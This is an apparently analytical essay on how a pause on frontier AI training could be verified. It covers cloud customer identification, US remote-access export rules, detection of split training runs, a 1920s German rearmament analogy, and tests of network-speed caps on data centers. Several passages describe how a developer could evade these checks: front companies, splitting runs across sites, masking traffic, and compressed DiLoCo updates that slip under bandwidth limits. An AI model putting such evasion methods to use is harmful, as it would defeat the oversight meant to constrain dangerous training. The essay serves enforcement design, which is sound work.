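Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out the idea in more detail. They compare cloud companies with airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. Take an invented front company, Birch, which asks an operator for 20,000 H100s for 100 days and will pay with Alder's money. Under a full scheme, the operator would do the following:

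1. Identify the customer. The operator obtains Birch's registration papers and checks the identity of whoever signs for it. This establishes that Birch exists.
2. Trace the beneficial owner. The operator follows the shares up through any holding companies. American banks generally look for anyone who holds at least 25 percent, plus one person who controls the company. Five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below that line. Alder might hold no shares at all, if it financed Birch with a loan and an option on the finished model, so the operator should also ask where the money comes from and who will log in.
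3. Measure use. At full speed, Birch's chips would perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and at 40 percent of peak they would perform 6.9 × 10²⁵. Alder's ceiling of 10²⁶ lies between the two. An invoice gives only the higher figure, so the operator also needs readings of how hard the chips worked.
4. Flag large training jobs. Heim and colleagues think that operators can probably recognize large-scale training from technical data they already have. Operators cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or which safety tests it ran, without access to the customer's code.
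5. Report. The operator tells a regulator who the customer is and how much it used, and the regulator combines reports from different operators.
6. Refuse. The operator turns Birch away, or cuts it off if the facts emerge later.

A compute regulator would have so few large customers to examine that it could investigate each one individually, which no banking regulator can do. Roughly 12 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. Even if customers had rented all of them in lots of 2,500, there would have been only about 4,800 customers. By comparison, American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year.

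### American rules since 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any that trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce issued a final rule. The proposal would not have covered American customers, though Heim and colleagues recommended including those that train frontier models. Birch could have avoided the rule by registering in Delaware with American shareholders.

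The House passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither had moved further as of June 2026, according to the bill trackers Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* and wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

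The act would treat remote access to a chip as an export, even when the chip is in the United States. As Tan explains, BIS could then require cloud companies to verify their buyers and end users, with civil and criminal penalties for those that failed to. The act itself does not impose these checks. In June 2026, Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar proposed a weaker bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A company that profits from a suspicious customer has little reason to report it.

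The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet falls outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS narrowed that position with a rule that requires a license to export chips if the exporter knows they will supply significant compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that Commerce used emergency-style powers to skip the usual public comment period before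 the rule took effect.

According to Morrison Foerster, the condition still applies if an operator later changes how it uses the chips, or if the chips pass to someone who had no part in the original sale. The firm also calls BIS's assertions about whether earlier rentals of this kind were lawful "contestable", so some old contracts may end up in court.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For a given chip, this is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit is

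12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s.

INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia was about seven times that size. At 40 percent of peak, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit would cover any single site large enough to matter for Alder's ceiling. However, 40 sites with 750 H100s each would all fall just below the limit, and together could reach the ceiling in about three months. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked" data centers together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. Sites that train one model together arguably fit that description, but an operator that runs only one of them might not know the others exist.

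The rule has other gaps as a model for a pause. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, so an operator must be able to tell this work from training a language model. It also does not cover data centers in the United States. Tan warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American sites. Most importantly, the due diligence covers only owners from embargoed countries. An operator in Malaysia could trace Birch's money to Alder's American headquarters and find nothing that the rule forbids.

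The EU's AI Act does not require cloud companies to identify customers who rent chips. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export or transship advanced American AI chips, but the rule does not cover how the chips are used. Operators in Malaysia, Singapore and Japan must still check whether customers are Chinese-owned if they want to keep buying American chips. A pause could likewise attach a condition to the sale of every advanced chip, forbidding anyone to use it to train above the ceiling.

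### What company-formation firms did when researchers posed as customers

Cloud companies have too short a record of checking identities to show how well they would do it, but finance has a longer one. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international rules on identification. Under these rules, the firms should obtain proof of the real owner's identity, such as a notarized copy of a passport.

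The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They chose at random which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption. In others, the customer worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or had a background that suggested a link to terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the identification rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

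Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no measurable difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were less willing to deal with customers who seemed linked to terrorism, but many were surprisingly indifferent to signs of corruption.

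These rates make it easy to shop around. If firms decide independently and five of them reply, the chance that at least one asks for no proper identification is

1 − 0.52⁵ = 96 percent.

Suppose that cloud operators are far stricter, and each has only a one in twenty chance of accepting Birch without a real check. If twenty operators could supply the cluster, the chance that at least one would accept Birch would still be 64 percent. But Birch would probably have to approach several others first. If those operators had to report the requests they refused, as American banks must report many suspicious transactions that customers attempt but don't complete, the regulator might know about Birch before Birch found a supplier. A duty to report refusals may therefore help more than a small improvement in each operator's checks.

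The experiment is an imperfect guide to cloud computing. The researchers measured what firms asked for by email, and some might have demanded more before completing the sale. Firms that did not reply may have been refusing. A company-formation firm also earns perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand dollars from a customer it never meets, whereas Birch's contract would be worth $96 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Any operator would investigate whether such a customer could pay, and that investigation could reveal Alder's money.

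The effect of offering extra money is the most worrying result for a pause, because a large contract gives an operator a similar reason to overlook who the customer is. The result matches the conduct of the Malaysian operator that advised its Chinese customer to rent through a local company. Rules on identity checks rely on the operator wanting to know who its customer is. When it would rather not know, the penalty has to outweigh the profit, and someone other than the operator has to review the customer's file. The regulator could also send test customers, as the researchers did, and could do so regularly because there are only a few dozen large operators to test.

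### The missing ownership register

Ideally, an operator or official who suspected Birch could look up its owners in a register. The United States began to build one in January 2024, under a law Congress passed three years earlier. More than 30 million small companies were due to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crime unit. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but no longer had to name American owners.

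Cloud companies had no right to search the register, but investigators did. Without the domestic entries, an official who received a report about a Delaware company would have to subpoena banks and the company's formation agent, which would take too long if the training run lasted only three months. Like the 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule, the register therefore fails when an American developer hides behind an American front company. A pause would need its own disclosure rule, requiring any company that rents more than a set number of chips to name its owners and whoever finances it.

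### Splitting a run among accounts

Birch could also rent less from each operator. This structuring works only if no one adds up the rentals. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways of hiding a run from a cloud company and proposes a method for detecting each.

| Form | Example | What gives it away | What would weaken detection |
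|---|---|---|---|
| One job after another | Ten jobs of ten days each, every one starting from the last one's weights | The customer's total compute | Jobs under different customers' names |
| Jobs at the same time | 40 sites with 750 H100s each train one model | Data passing between the jobs | Methods that exchange very little data |
| Masking | Artificial internet traffic makes training look like a chat service | Total compute and speed, which fake activity cannot reduce | Genuine services that use just as much |

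Their method starts by sorting individual jobs. A job counts as potential training if it passes any of three limits: total operations, operations per second, or the rate at which its machines exchange data. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ on total operations when the law's threshold is 10²⁶, so that pieces as small as a hundredth of a run still count. The method then adds up a customer's potential training jobs, including jobs that ran in sequence and jobs that ran side by side while exchanging data. The regulator inspects the customer if the sum passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, that speed is

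10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

or about 2,600 H100s at 40 percent of peak.

The speed limit is useful because it doesn't depend on where one job ends and the next begins, so it treats ten short jobs on 12,000 chips the same as one long job. Seferis and Fist do not try to stop very slow runs, since a model that takes more than three years to train would be out of date when finished. That seems right unless a pause binds nearly everyone, in which case a patient evader could wait that long.

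The method also produces many false alarms. A thousand H100s used only to answer customers' questions pass 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, so every large chat service would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because missing a dangerous run would be worse than an unnecessary inspection, and only a few companies are large enough to matter. Inspectors would then have to determine what the chips were doing, which is difficult.

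Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on stated assumptions, not experiments, and they note that the public data sets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. Two of their assumptions look weak. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be capable of frontier training, yet newcomers such as Datasection can enter the market quickly, and a split run could use even smaller suppliers. They also assume that identity checks let an operator "essentially know which customer runs which workloads". Their argument depends mostly on this second assumption, because they add up computation separately for each customer. If 40 front companies each trained at one site, each would use 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Each would count as a potential trainer, but none would come near the legal threshold or the speed limit.

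A regulator could repair part of this by comparing jobs across customers. Even 4,800 customers make only about 11.5 million pairs, which a computer could quickly check for regular exchanges of data. Whether the check works would depend on how much data a distributed run sends. Seferis and Fist argue, from experiments with models of up to a billion weights and four servers, that a thousandfold reduction would still leave a detectable amount. In the later Covenant-72B run, compression and rarer exchanges together cut what each node sent to about 1/2,200 of the amount in ordinary training. A threshold of a thousandth of ordinary traffic would miss that, while one ten times lower would catch it but also flag many companies that merely copy files between clouds. Measuring uploads and downloads together may work better, since each node downloaded about 16 times as much as it uploaded.

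Seferis and Fist say their method fails in one case, when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. They are referring to models made of "experts" that a developer trains separately and later combines, which researchers have tried only well below frontier scale. Reinforcement learning already comes close to the same problem, because the sites that generate attempts exchange so little data. The method is therefore more convincing for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, the work a paused developer could most easily continue.

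The law can help where detection is uncertain. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and anyone who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. A pause could likewise make it an offence to divide a training run to stay below a threshold. Prosecutors would then need to prove only that Alder had arranged the split for that purpose, and every manager who signed one of the 40 contracts could confess to a part in the offence.

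### Privacy, outsiders, resellers and owners

Customers have good reasons to keep their computing private. Competitors can infer from the size and timing of a training run when to expect a new model, and Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what users run, although they could. Heim and colleagues answer that a regulator needs only the type of job and the amount of compute. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with identifiers. Every operator would have to use the same identifier for a given customer, or that customer's compute total would be wrong, so a trusted body would have to keep the list matching names to identifiers.

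This intrusion seems modest while it affects only the largest customers, but it would probably spread to smaller ones. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in four years a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A customer could complete that run in 100 days with about 360 H100s. A regulator that kept lowering its threshold to match would soon be reading the usage records of universities and ordinary companies.

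Operators outside the scheme are a bigger problem. Heim and colleagues think its success depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to the least strict one. The American government's leverage is its control over chips. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and blacklisting of the companies involved. The threat works only on countries that want American chips. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centers toward Chinese alternatives, and that BIS already struggles to police hardware exports with its current staff. Chinese suppliers have few chips to spare, so American leverage is probably strongest now and will decline.

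Resellers add a layer between the operator and the user. Datasection's dealings with Tencent went through a third party, and an operator that identifies only its direct customer would record only the reseller's name. The 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers for this reason. A pause could require anyone who passes on access to more than a set number of chips to identify and report the next customer, and so on down to the company whose staff log in. Each extra company in the chain might lie, but it also keeps invoices that an auditor can compare with the operator's.

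Some of the most important developers, such as Google and Meta, can train on their own chips without renting any. Heim and colleagues would count internal teams as customers so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Google's cloud business, for example, would have to report on Google's researchers. That would create a record, and falsifying it could be a crime. But an identity check is useful because the operator and the customer are separate companies, and at least one of them may prefer to obey the law. When one company is both, no second party can refuse the job, and a regulator would need its own measurements from inside the data center.

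## Germany's secret rearmament in the Soviet Union, 1921 to 1933

The chip rentals and smuggling cases are only a few years old, and nobody knows how they will end. Germany's secret weapons work in the Soviet Union after the First World War ran for twelve years, and historians have since read archives from both countries. The German army moved forbidden work to a place where inspectors could not go, much as Alder might move a training run. This is a single case, so it can show how such an arrangement works but not how often one succeeds, and the evader was a national army rather than a company.

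### What the treaty forbade, and where

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having military aircraft, tanks, poison gas or submarines. Some of the bans applied only to German soil. In the U.S. State Department's annotated text, *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material* barred Germany from manufacturing gas or tanks at home or importing them. The air force ban in *Section III.—Air clauses* had no such geographical limit, and *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training* barred Germany from sending military missions to any foreign country.

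An army flying school near Moscow would therefore clearly break the treaty, while a private German factory there might not. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, calls private production abroad a "legal" way around the restrictions, even when the German military subsidized it. A pause that covered only training "in the United States" would have the same gap.

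The Allies set up three control commissions, for the army, the navy and aircraft. Under the articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, their inspectors could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked and demand any documents they needed. Germany paid for the commissions, which cost about 29 million gold marks in total. The army commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. In the autumn of 1924 it made almost 800 visits in six weeks.

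The inspectors' main difficulty inside Germany was that military and civilian industry used the same equipment. A British general on the commission reported that the machinery for making sporting rifles and military rifles was practically identical, and nitrogen compounds could become either fertilizer or gunpowder. An inspector trying to tell whether a chip is training a model or serving customers would face a similar problem. The commissions also had no power to punish violations and, Burns and Urquidi explain, had to ask the Allied governments to act.

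The Allied inspectors had no powers in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the Treaty of Versailles and wanted it to fail. The aircraft inspectors also left early, in the spring of 1922, when the Allies replaced the air commission with a smaller committee that needed German permission for most inspections. That March, the German army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in Soviet Russia.

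### From factories to bases

Germany and Soviet Russia had little in common except hostility to the postwar settlement and to Poland, which had gained territory from both. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, sent an unofficial envoy to Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army. Talks on wider cooperation began in 1921. Ian Ona Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* describes the secret army office, Special Group Russia, that found German firms willing to work in the Soviet Union and helped them negotiate. In April 1922 the two countries restored diplomatic relations in the Treaty of Rapallo, which made it easier for German companies and money to enter the Soviet Union openly.

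Seeckt first wanted to move whole factories to the Soviet Union. The usual contract was a concession, under which a foreign company leased and managed a Soviet plant and shared the profits with the state. Over twelve years, Red Army negotiators worked on 255 concessions and technical aid agreements with German firms. The German army invested directly in some of them, including the Junkers aircraft plant at Fili, outside Moscow, and Bersol, a group of poison gas laboratories and factories near Samara.

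Most of these ventures failed because the Soviet economy was in ruins after the civil war. Johnson writes in an earlier War on the Rocks article, *Sowing the Wind*, that Fili became one of the country's most productive aircraft plants but lost Junkers a great deal of money. From the mid-1920s, the two armies turned to small joint bases for training and testing.

| Site | Years | Cover | What Germany did there | What the Soviet side received |
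|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fili, aircraft plant | Production from 1923 | A commercial concession | Built aircraft beyond the inspectors' reach | A modernized factory |
| Lipetsk, flying school | 1926–33 | A scientific testing and training station | Trained pilots and tested prototypes | Training for its airmen and access to the technology |
| Tomka, gas testing site | 1928–31 | Its predecessor's staff posed as employees of a Society for Agricultural Products | Tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft | Joint research and German specialists |
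| Kama, tank school near Kazan | 1929–33 | A code name, TEKO | Trained officers and tested tanks | Tank components, designs and training |

Tomka replaced an earlier site at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, where some tests had been so inaccurate that the location became a problem. The first aircraft at Lipetsk came from a third country, the Netherlands. The German army had ordered 100 planes from the Dutch company Fokker during the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. The crisis ended before they arrived, and the army needed somewhere to use them.

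The army paid for its share from "black funds" hidden from the German government, while the companies invested hoping to profit. The flying school at Lipetsk cost about 4 million Reichsmarks in 1929, its most expensive year. By then the cabinet had approved a secret five-year rearmament program worth 350 million, an average of 70 million a year. According to War on the Rocks, testing a few prototypes in secret saved the army money on research and development.

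Historians disagree about how much the civilian government knew. In 1922 Seeckt wrote that even the government's official knowledge of the work "must be entirely excluded", and Johnson describes the government of 1926 as largely ignorant of it. Burns and Urquidi cite research finding that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea. If some ministers knew nothing, they could have assured the Allies in good faith that Germany was complying. An AI company's executives could likewise give honest assurances about a foreign project that nobody had told them about, so an inspector would need to question the people who handle the project's money and staff.

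The Soviet government wanted military training and technology as well as rent. It sent 156 senior officers to Germany for maneuvers and courses, and German firms supplied machine tools and engineers for its arms factories. According to a Red Army report, several Soviet tanks had features that came from the Kama tank school, including a suspension from the German firm Krupp, welded hulls and gun sights. By 1931 Germans were managing about half of the Soviet chemical weapons program. The Soviet air force also stole blueprints from its partners when they offered less than it wanted.

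### A submarine designer in The Hague

The German navy hid its submarine work behind a Dutch company, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), or engineering office for shipbuilding, which opened in The Hague in 1922 with a subsidy from the navy. Burns and Urquidi say its main purpose was to maintain technical standards and follow the latest developments in submarine construction. Because the company was Dutch, the inspectors in Germany could not reach its drawings.

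IvS also designed submarines that foreign shipyards built for other navies, so its customers paid for part of the development. One boat launched in Finland in 1933 served as the prototype for the first submarines that Germany built openly two years later. This work kept German designers in practice and let the German navy learn from trials of the boats without keeping any submarines in Germany.

IvS is the closest parallel to an affiliate or front company that trains a model on Alder's behalf. It was legally registered and did real work for real customers, so checking that it existed would have revealed nothing wrong. An inspector would have had to ask who paid it and who received its designs. Allied naval inspectors had already met a similar problem in Germany in 1920, when they found a firm making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer. The German authorities refused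 to show them the drawings or stop the work. Burns and Urquidi doubt that this broke the treaty, because the treaty banned submarines and the firm was making only parts for export.

### What twelve years abroad produced

Lipetsk trained about 120 German fighter pilots and more than 300 ground staff. According to War on the Rocks, nearly 1,000 Germans lived at the base in all, including others who worked there. By comparison, a May 1926 agreement, described in the U.S. State Department's notes to the treaty, allowed no more than 36 members of the German army and navy to hold pilot's licenses over the next six years. The Allies withdrew their remaining air inspectors in August 1926, the year Lipetsk began training German pilots.

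Kama was smaller. Johnson counts more than 200 German and Soviet students there, but only about 30 Germans seem to have qualified as tank specialists. If both figures are right, most of the students were Soviet. The bases also helped Germany design weapons. Germany developed dozens of aircraft prototypes, and all seven of its aircraft manufacturers sent planes to Lipetsk for testing. Krupp, Daimler and other firms tested tanks at Kama. Johnson traces the Panzer I to IV to this work, though other accounts mention only the first two.

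Some of the most useful results were negative. Tests in the Soviet Union convinced German commanders that poison gas would not fit their new way of fighting, which relied on fast-moving tanks, aircraft and infantry. An AI developer can also benefit from learning which training methods to abandon.

Germany acquired few weapons through this work. In the spring of 1931 its army had ten tanks, all still being tested. Its rearmament plan of 1932 called for an air force of 150 planes. In 1935 Hitler said that Germany had surrendered 15,714 fighters and bombers after the First World War, a figure that the U.S. State Department reproduces. The bases preserved Germany's ability to rearm, but the country still had to build factories, train crews and mass-produce weapons.

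Historians disagree about how much the partnership mattered after Hitler came to power in 1933. Johnson, whose book *Faustian Bargain* (2021) draws on Russian and German archives, argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without its technical results. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* presents the partnership as the only reason Germany could build thousands of advanced planes and tanks in six years.

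Burns and Urquidi conclude that the evasions of 1920 to 1932 did not significantly increase Germany's military capacity. They give more credit to things the treaty allowed, such as careful selection of recruits, good leadership and strict discipline. They also find that Germany did not expand its illegal work after the inspectors left in 1927.

Johnson has better evidence about the Soviet Union. Burns and Urquidi wrote more than twenty years before the Russian archives opened and dealt with the Soviet bases only briefly. They found that the evasions did not grow after 1927, which is hard to reconcile with the expansion of Lipetsk that year, the opening of Tomka and Kama, and a peak in cooperation in 1931. But their judgment about military strength in 1932 is consistent with the small number of tanks and planes. The value of the bases was in preparing Germany for later rearmament. Within two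 years of taking power, Hitler had tripled the size of the army and re-established an air force whose instructors included Lipetsk graduates.

Johnson's stronger claim, that Hitler could not have gone to war without the Soviet bases, is hard to prove. Germany also had a legal civil aircraft industry, an airline that trained pilots, and large engineering firms. Without the bases, it would probably have rearmed more slowly and with worse tanks and aircraft, but the numbers of graduates and prototypes don't show how many years the bases saved.

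### Exposed, and left alone

The owner of Junkers helped expose the secret by passing details to members of the German parliament after the company's heavy losses at Fili. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published the story under a headline that began "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany!" In a speech to parliament on 16 December, Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former chancellor, condemned the army's Soviet links and its support for illegal right-wing militias. The government lost a vote of no confidence. The next cabinet was further to the right, and the defense minister kept his job.

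On 12 December, nine days after the newspaper report, the Allies signed the protocol that ended the army commission, and its last inspectors left on 31 January 1927. In a final report quoted in War on the Rocks, the commission declared that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Cooperation with the Soviet Union paused briefly, then grew. Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, approved the new phase.

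A second scandal, in 1928, revealed that the navy had secretly financed a film studio and other unlikely businesses, and that Germany was building submarines and aircraft in breach of the treaty. Johnson recalls in the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson* that the Allies again did nothing, which he considers one of the most surprising findings of his research.

German courts punished people who disclosed violations. In March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer, about the army's secret links with the aviation industry. Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with betraying military secrets. At a closed trial in November 1931, government witnesses confirmed that the information was true. The judges refused to hear any of the 19 defense witnesses and held that it was irrelevant whether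 some people already knew the facts. They sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, and Ossietzky served 227 days. Other Germans who had revealed hidden weapons stores received sentences of 10 to 15 years.

The Allies had several reasons for not acting. Britain saw Germany as a future partner and did not share France's view of it as a future enemy. British and American companies wanted to do business in Germany. France could not easily act alone. In 1923 it used the strongest sanction available, sending troops to occupy the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germany then refused to cooperate with French and Belgian inspectors. Inspections almost stopped for nearly two years, so the Allies lost much of their information.

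After 1927 the Allies also disagreed about who was responsible for supervising German disarmament. An Allied military committee in Paris kept looking for violations in German newspapers and company catalogues, and reported what it found to the Allied ambassadors. The British representative refused to join formal protests because he thought supervision was now the League of Nations' responsibility. Burns and Urquidi judge that ordinary intelligence work was as good at finding violations as the commissions were. Even if they are right, better intelligence would not have resolved the disagreement over which body should respond to violations.

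Allied pressure did work on some violations inside Germany. In January 1925 the Allies refused to withdraw on schedule from the occupied zone around Cologne because Germany had not met its obligations. That June they gave Germany a list of thirteen kinds of violation, none of which concerned the work in the Soviet Union. By November Germany had dealt with so many of them that only three points remained in dispute, and the Allies agreed to leave. The pressure worked partly because the Allies had a list of demands and controlled the withdrawal that Germany wanted, though better relations after that year's Locarno agreements also helped.

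### What carries over to AI training

**Research and production.** The closest AI equivalent of Lipetsk is a small research laboratory. Suppose that Alder's foreign affiliate rents 500 H100s, which would cost about $9 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform

500 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in a year, or about a sixteenth of Alder's ceiling. The laboratory could test new training methods on small models and keep a skilled team together. Even a rule that covered affiliates would allow this if it limited only the compute used for each model. When the pause ended, Alder could apply several years of improvements at once, and the jump in capability might be larger and more sudden than if it had never stopped. Whether a pause should also restrict research is a difficult choice, because the same laboratory could work on making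 models safer.

A secret frontier run would require far more equipment than the German bases did. The flying school at Lipetsk had an airfield, a few dozen aircraft and about 140 Germans in an average summer. Alder's run would need 30,000 H100s, so it should be easier to find than a flying school, unless Alder spread the chips across many sites.

But Alder would have much less left to do than Germany once the work abroad was finished. German engineers who brought home a tank design still needed factories, steel and years of production. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. Alder could send it home over a one-gigabit-per-second line in about four and a half hours and run it on chips that already served its customers. German rearmament became increasingly visible after 1933, and the Allies had several years to respond but did not. Other governments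 might have no warning between the end of Alder's secret training run and widespread use of the model.

**Access.** If the training took place in another country, evaluators inside Alder's offices would be as badly placed as the Allied inspectors were. Even modern challenge inspections would help only if the host country had agreed to them. Governments enforcing a pause could, however, require the few makers of advanced AI chips to track where the chips go, whether or not the host country cooperated. The Allies lacked this advantage because many countries could build aircraft in the 1920s, and Germany bought some of its first planes for Lipetsk from the Netherlands.

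Alder's engineers could also work remotely, whereas German pilots had to travel to Lipetsk. An investigator would have fewer passports and train tickets to find, but more payments, logins and data transfers.

A private data center operator may want only rent, as the operators in Malaysia and Indonesia apparently did. A host government that knowingly hid a frontier run could ask for more, such as a copy of the weights or training for its own engineers. It could also copy the model from machines on its territory, as the Soviet air force copied blueprints. A company would have a strong reason to avoid such a host, because it would be giving a foreign government its most valuable product. A state might accept the bargain if it needed the help badly enough, as Germany did. Germany helped to modernize the Soviet army, then invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

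A host government can offer protection in return. Soviet police and censors could keep strangers away from Lipetsk as long as their government wanted the school there. An ordinary data center company could not protect Alder this way, so the German case is more relevant to a government-backed project than to a firm that rents chips under another name.

**Informers.** Junkers was an insider with a financial grievance, and a similar dispute could expose a secret training run. If Alder's partner lost money on the project, or a supplier went unpaid, either might go to a journalist or regulator. Prosecutors would support the informer in a country that enforced the pause, but in a country that was itself evading a treaty, the informer might have to choose between prison and exile, as Kreiser did. Whistleblower programs would need to offer refuge to people from such countries.

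**Speed of response.** The Allies began their general inspection in September 1924 and delivered the detailed list of violations in June 1925. The nine-month delay mattered little because the work would take years to produce an army. If Alder's three-month training run had started with the inspection, it would have ended six months before the list was ready. Parties to a pause would need to agree in advance what evidence is enough, who judges it and what happens next. For example, they could agree to stop chip deliveries to a country until inspectors have visited a suspected site there. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate each response while the training continued, and governments that disagreed about the evader's intentions could delay as long as Britain and France did.

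## Tests of monitoring tools at declared data centers

Even with full access to Alder's declared data centers, a verifier would need a way to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Researchers have proposed several tools for this and began testing some in 2026. The tools matter even if Alder does most of its secret training elsewhere, because a declared site could still contribute to a wider training run by exchanging data with sites the verifier doesn't know about.

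### Limits on network speed

A group of chips answering a user's question only has to receive and return text, and it needs no data from other groups. Ordinary training depends on constant exchanges between groups, so a verifier could hinder it by capping the speed of the links between them. The chips within each group would keep their fast connections, because a large model needs many chips to answer even one question.

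Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits each. If a training step lasts 10 seconds, each group must send

(1.34 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (10 seconds) = 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

A chip that serves the model to users handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips needs

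72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second,

or about 1/90,000 as much. A cap anywhere in this wide gap would leave the service running and make ordinary training hopelessly slow.

Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed protocol, the verifier and Alder agree on a limit, by default between 1 and 10 megabits per second. Alder then installs the verifier's monitoring software on its machines. Alder must either vouch that the software covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings, or prove both with security hardware. The verifier checks the software's reports against the limit.

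### The MIRI prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this system under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. They used two machines, each with two A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second link. They trained language models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights as examples of prohibited work, and had other models generate text, images and short videos as examples of permitted work. They set the limit at one megabyte (8 megabits) per second.

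| Workload | Traffic between the machines | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second | 1/100 |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second | 7/10 |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second | 2,000–3,000 times |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | None, then bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second | 150–200 times during a burst |

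The prototype's main evasion test used DiLoCo, a method in which machines train separately and rarely exchange results. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of traffic still stood out and set off the alarm.

But this was the plain 2023 form of DiLoCo, without the compression that later runs have used. Suppose the one-megabyte limit is a hard cap and Alder wants to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Sending one uncompressed update would take more than 15 days, while the 500 steps before it would take less than an hour and a half. If Alder could compress updates 73-fold, as Covenant-72B's developers did, sending one would take about five hours, and the chips would work about a fifth of the time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training by a factor of roughly 100. With this compression, the factor would be closer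 to five, and a three-month run would take more than a year. Nobody has shown that such strong compression works on a model of this size, but the safety margin is much smaller than the prototype's results suggest.

A stricter limit would restore some of the margin but would also restrict legitimate services. The image generator came close to the limit with only one request every two seconds, and the 72-chip group in the DeepSeek-R1 example would exceed it at full speed. The limit would have to be higher for larger groups and for some kinds of service, and each increase would also help anyone training a model.

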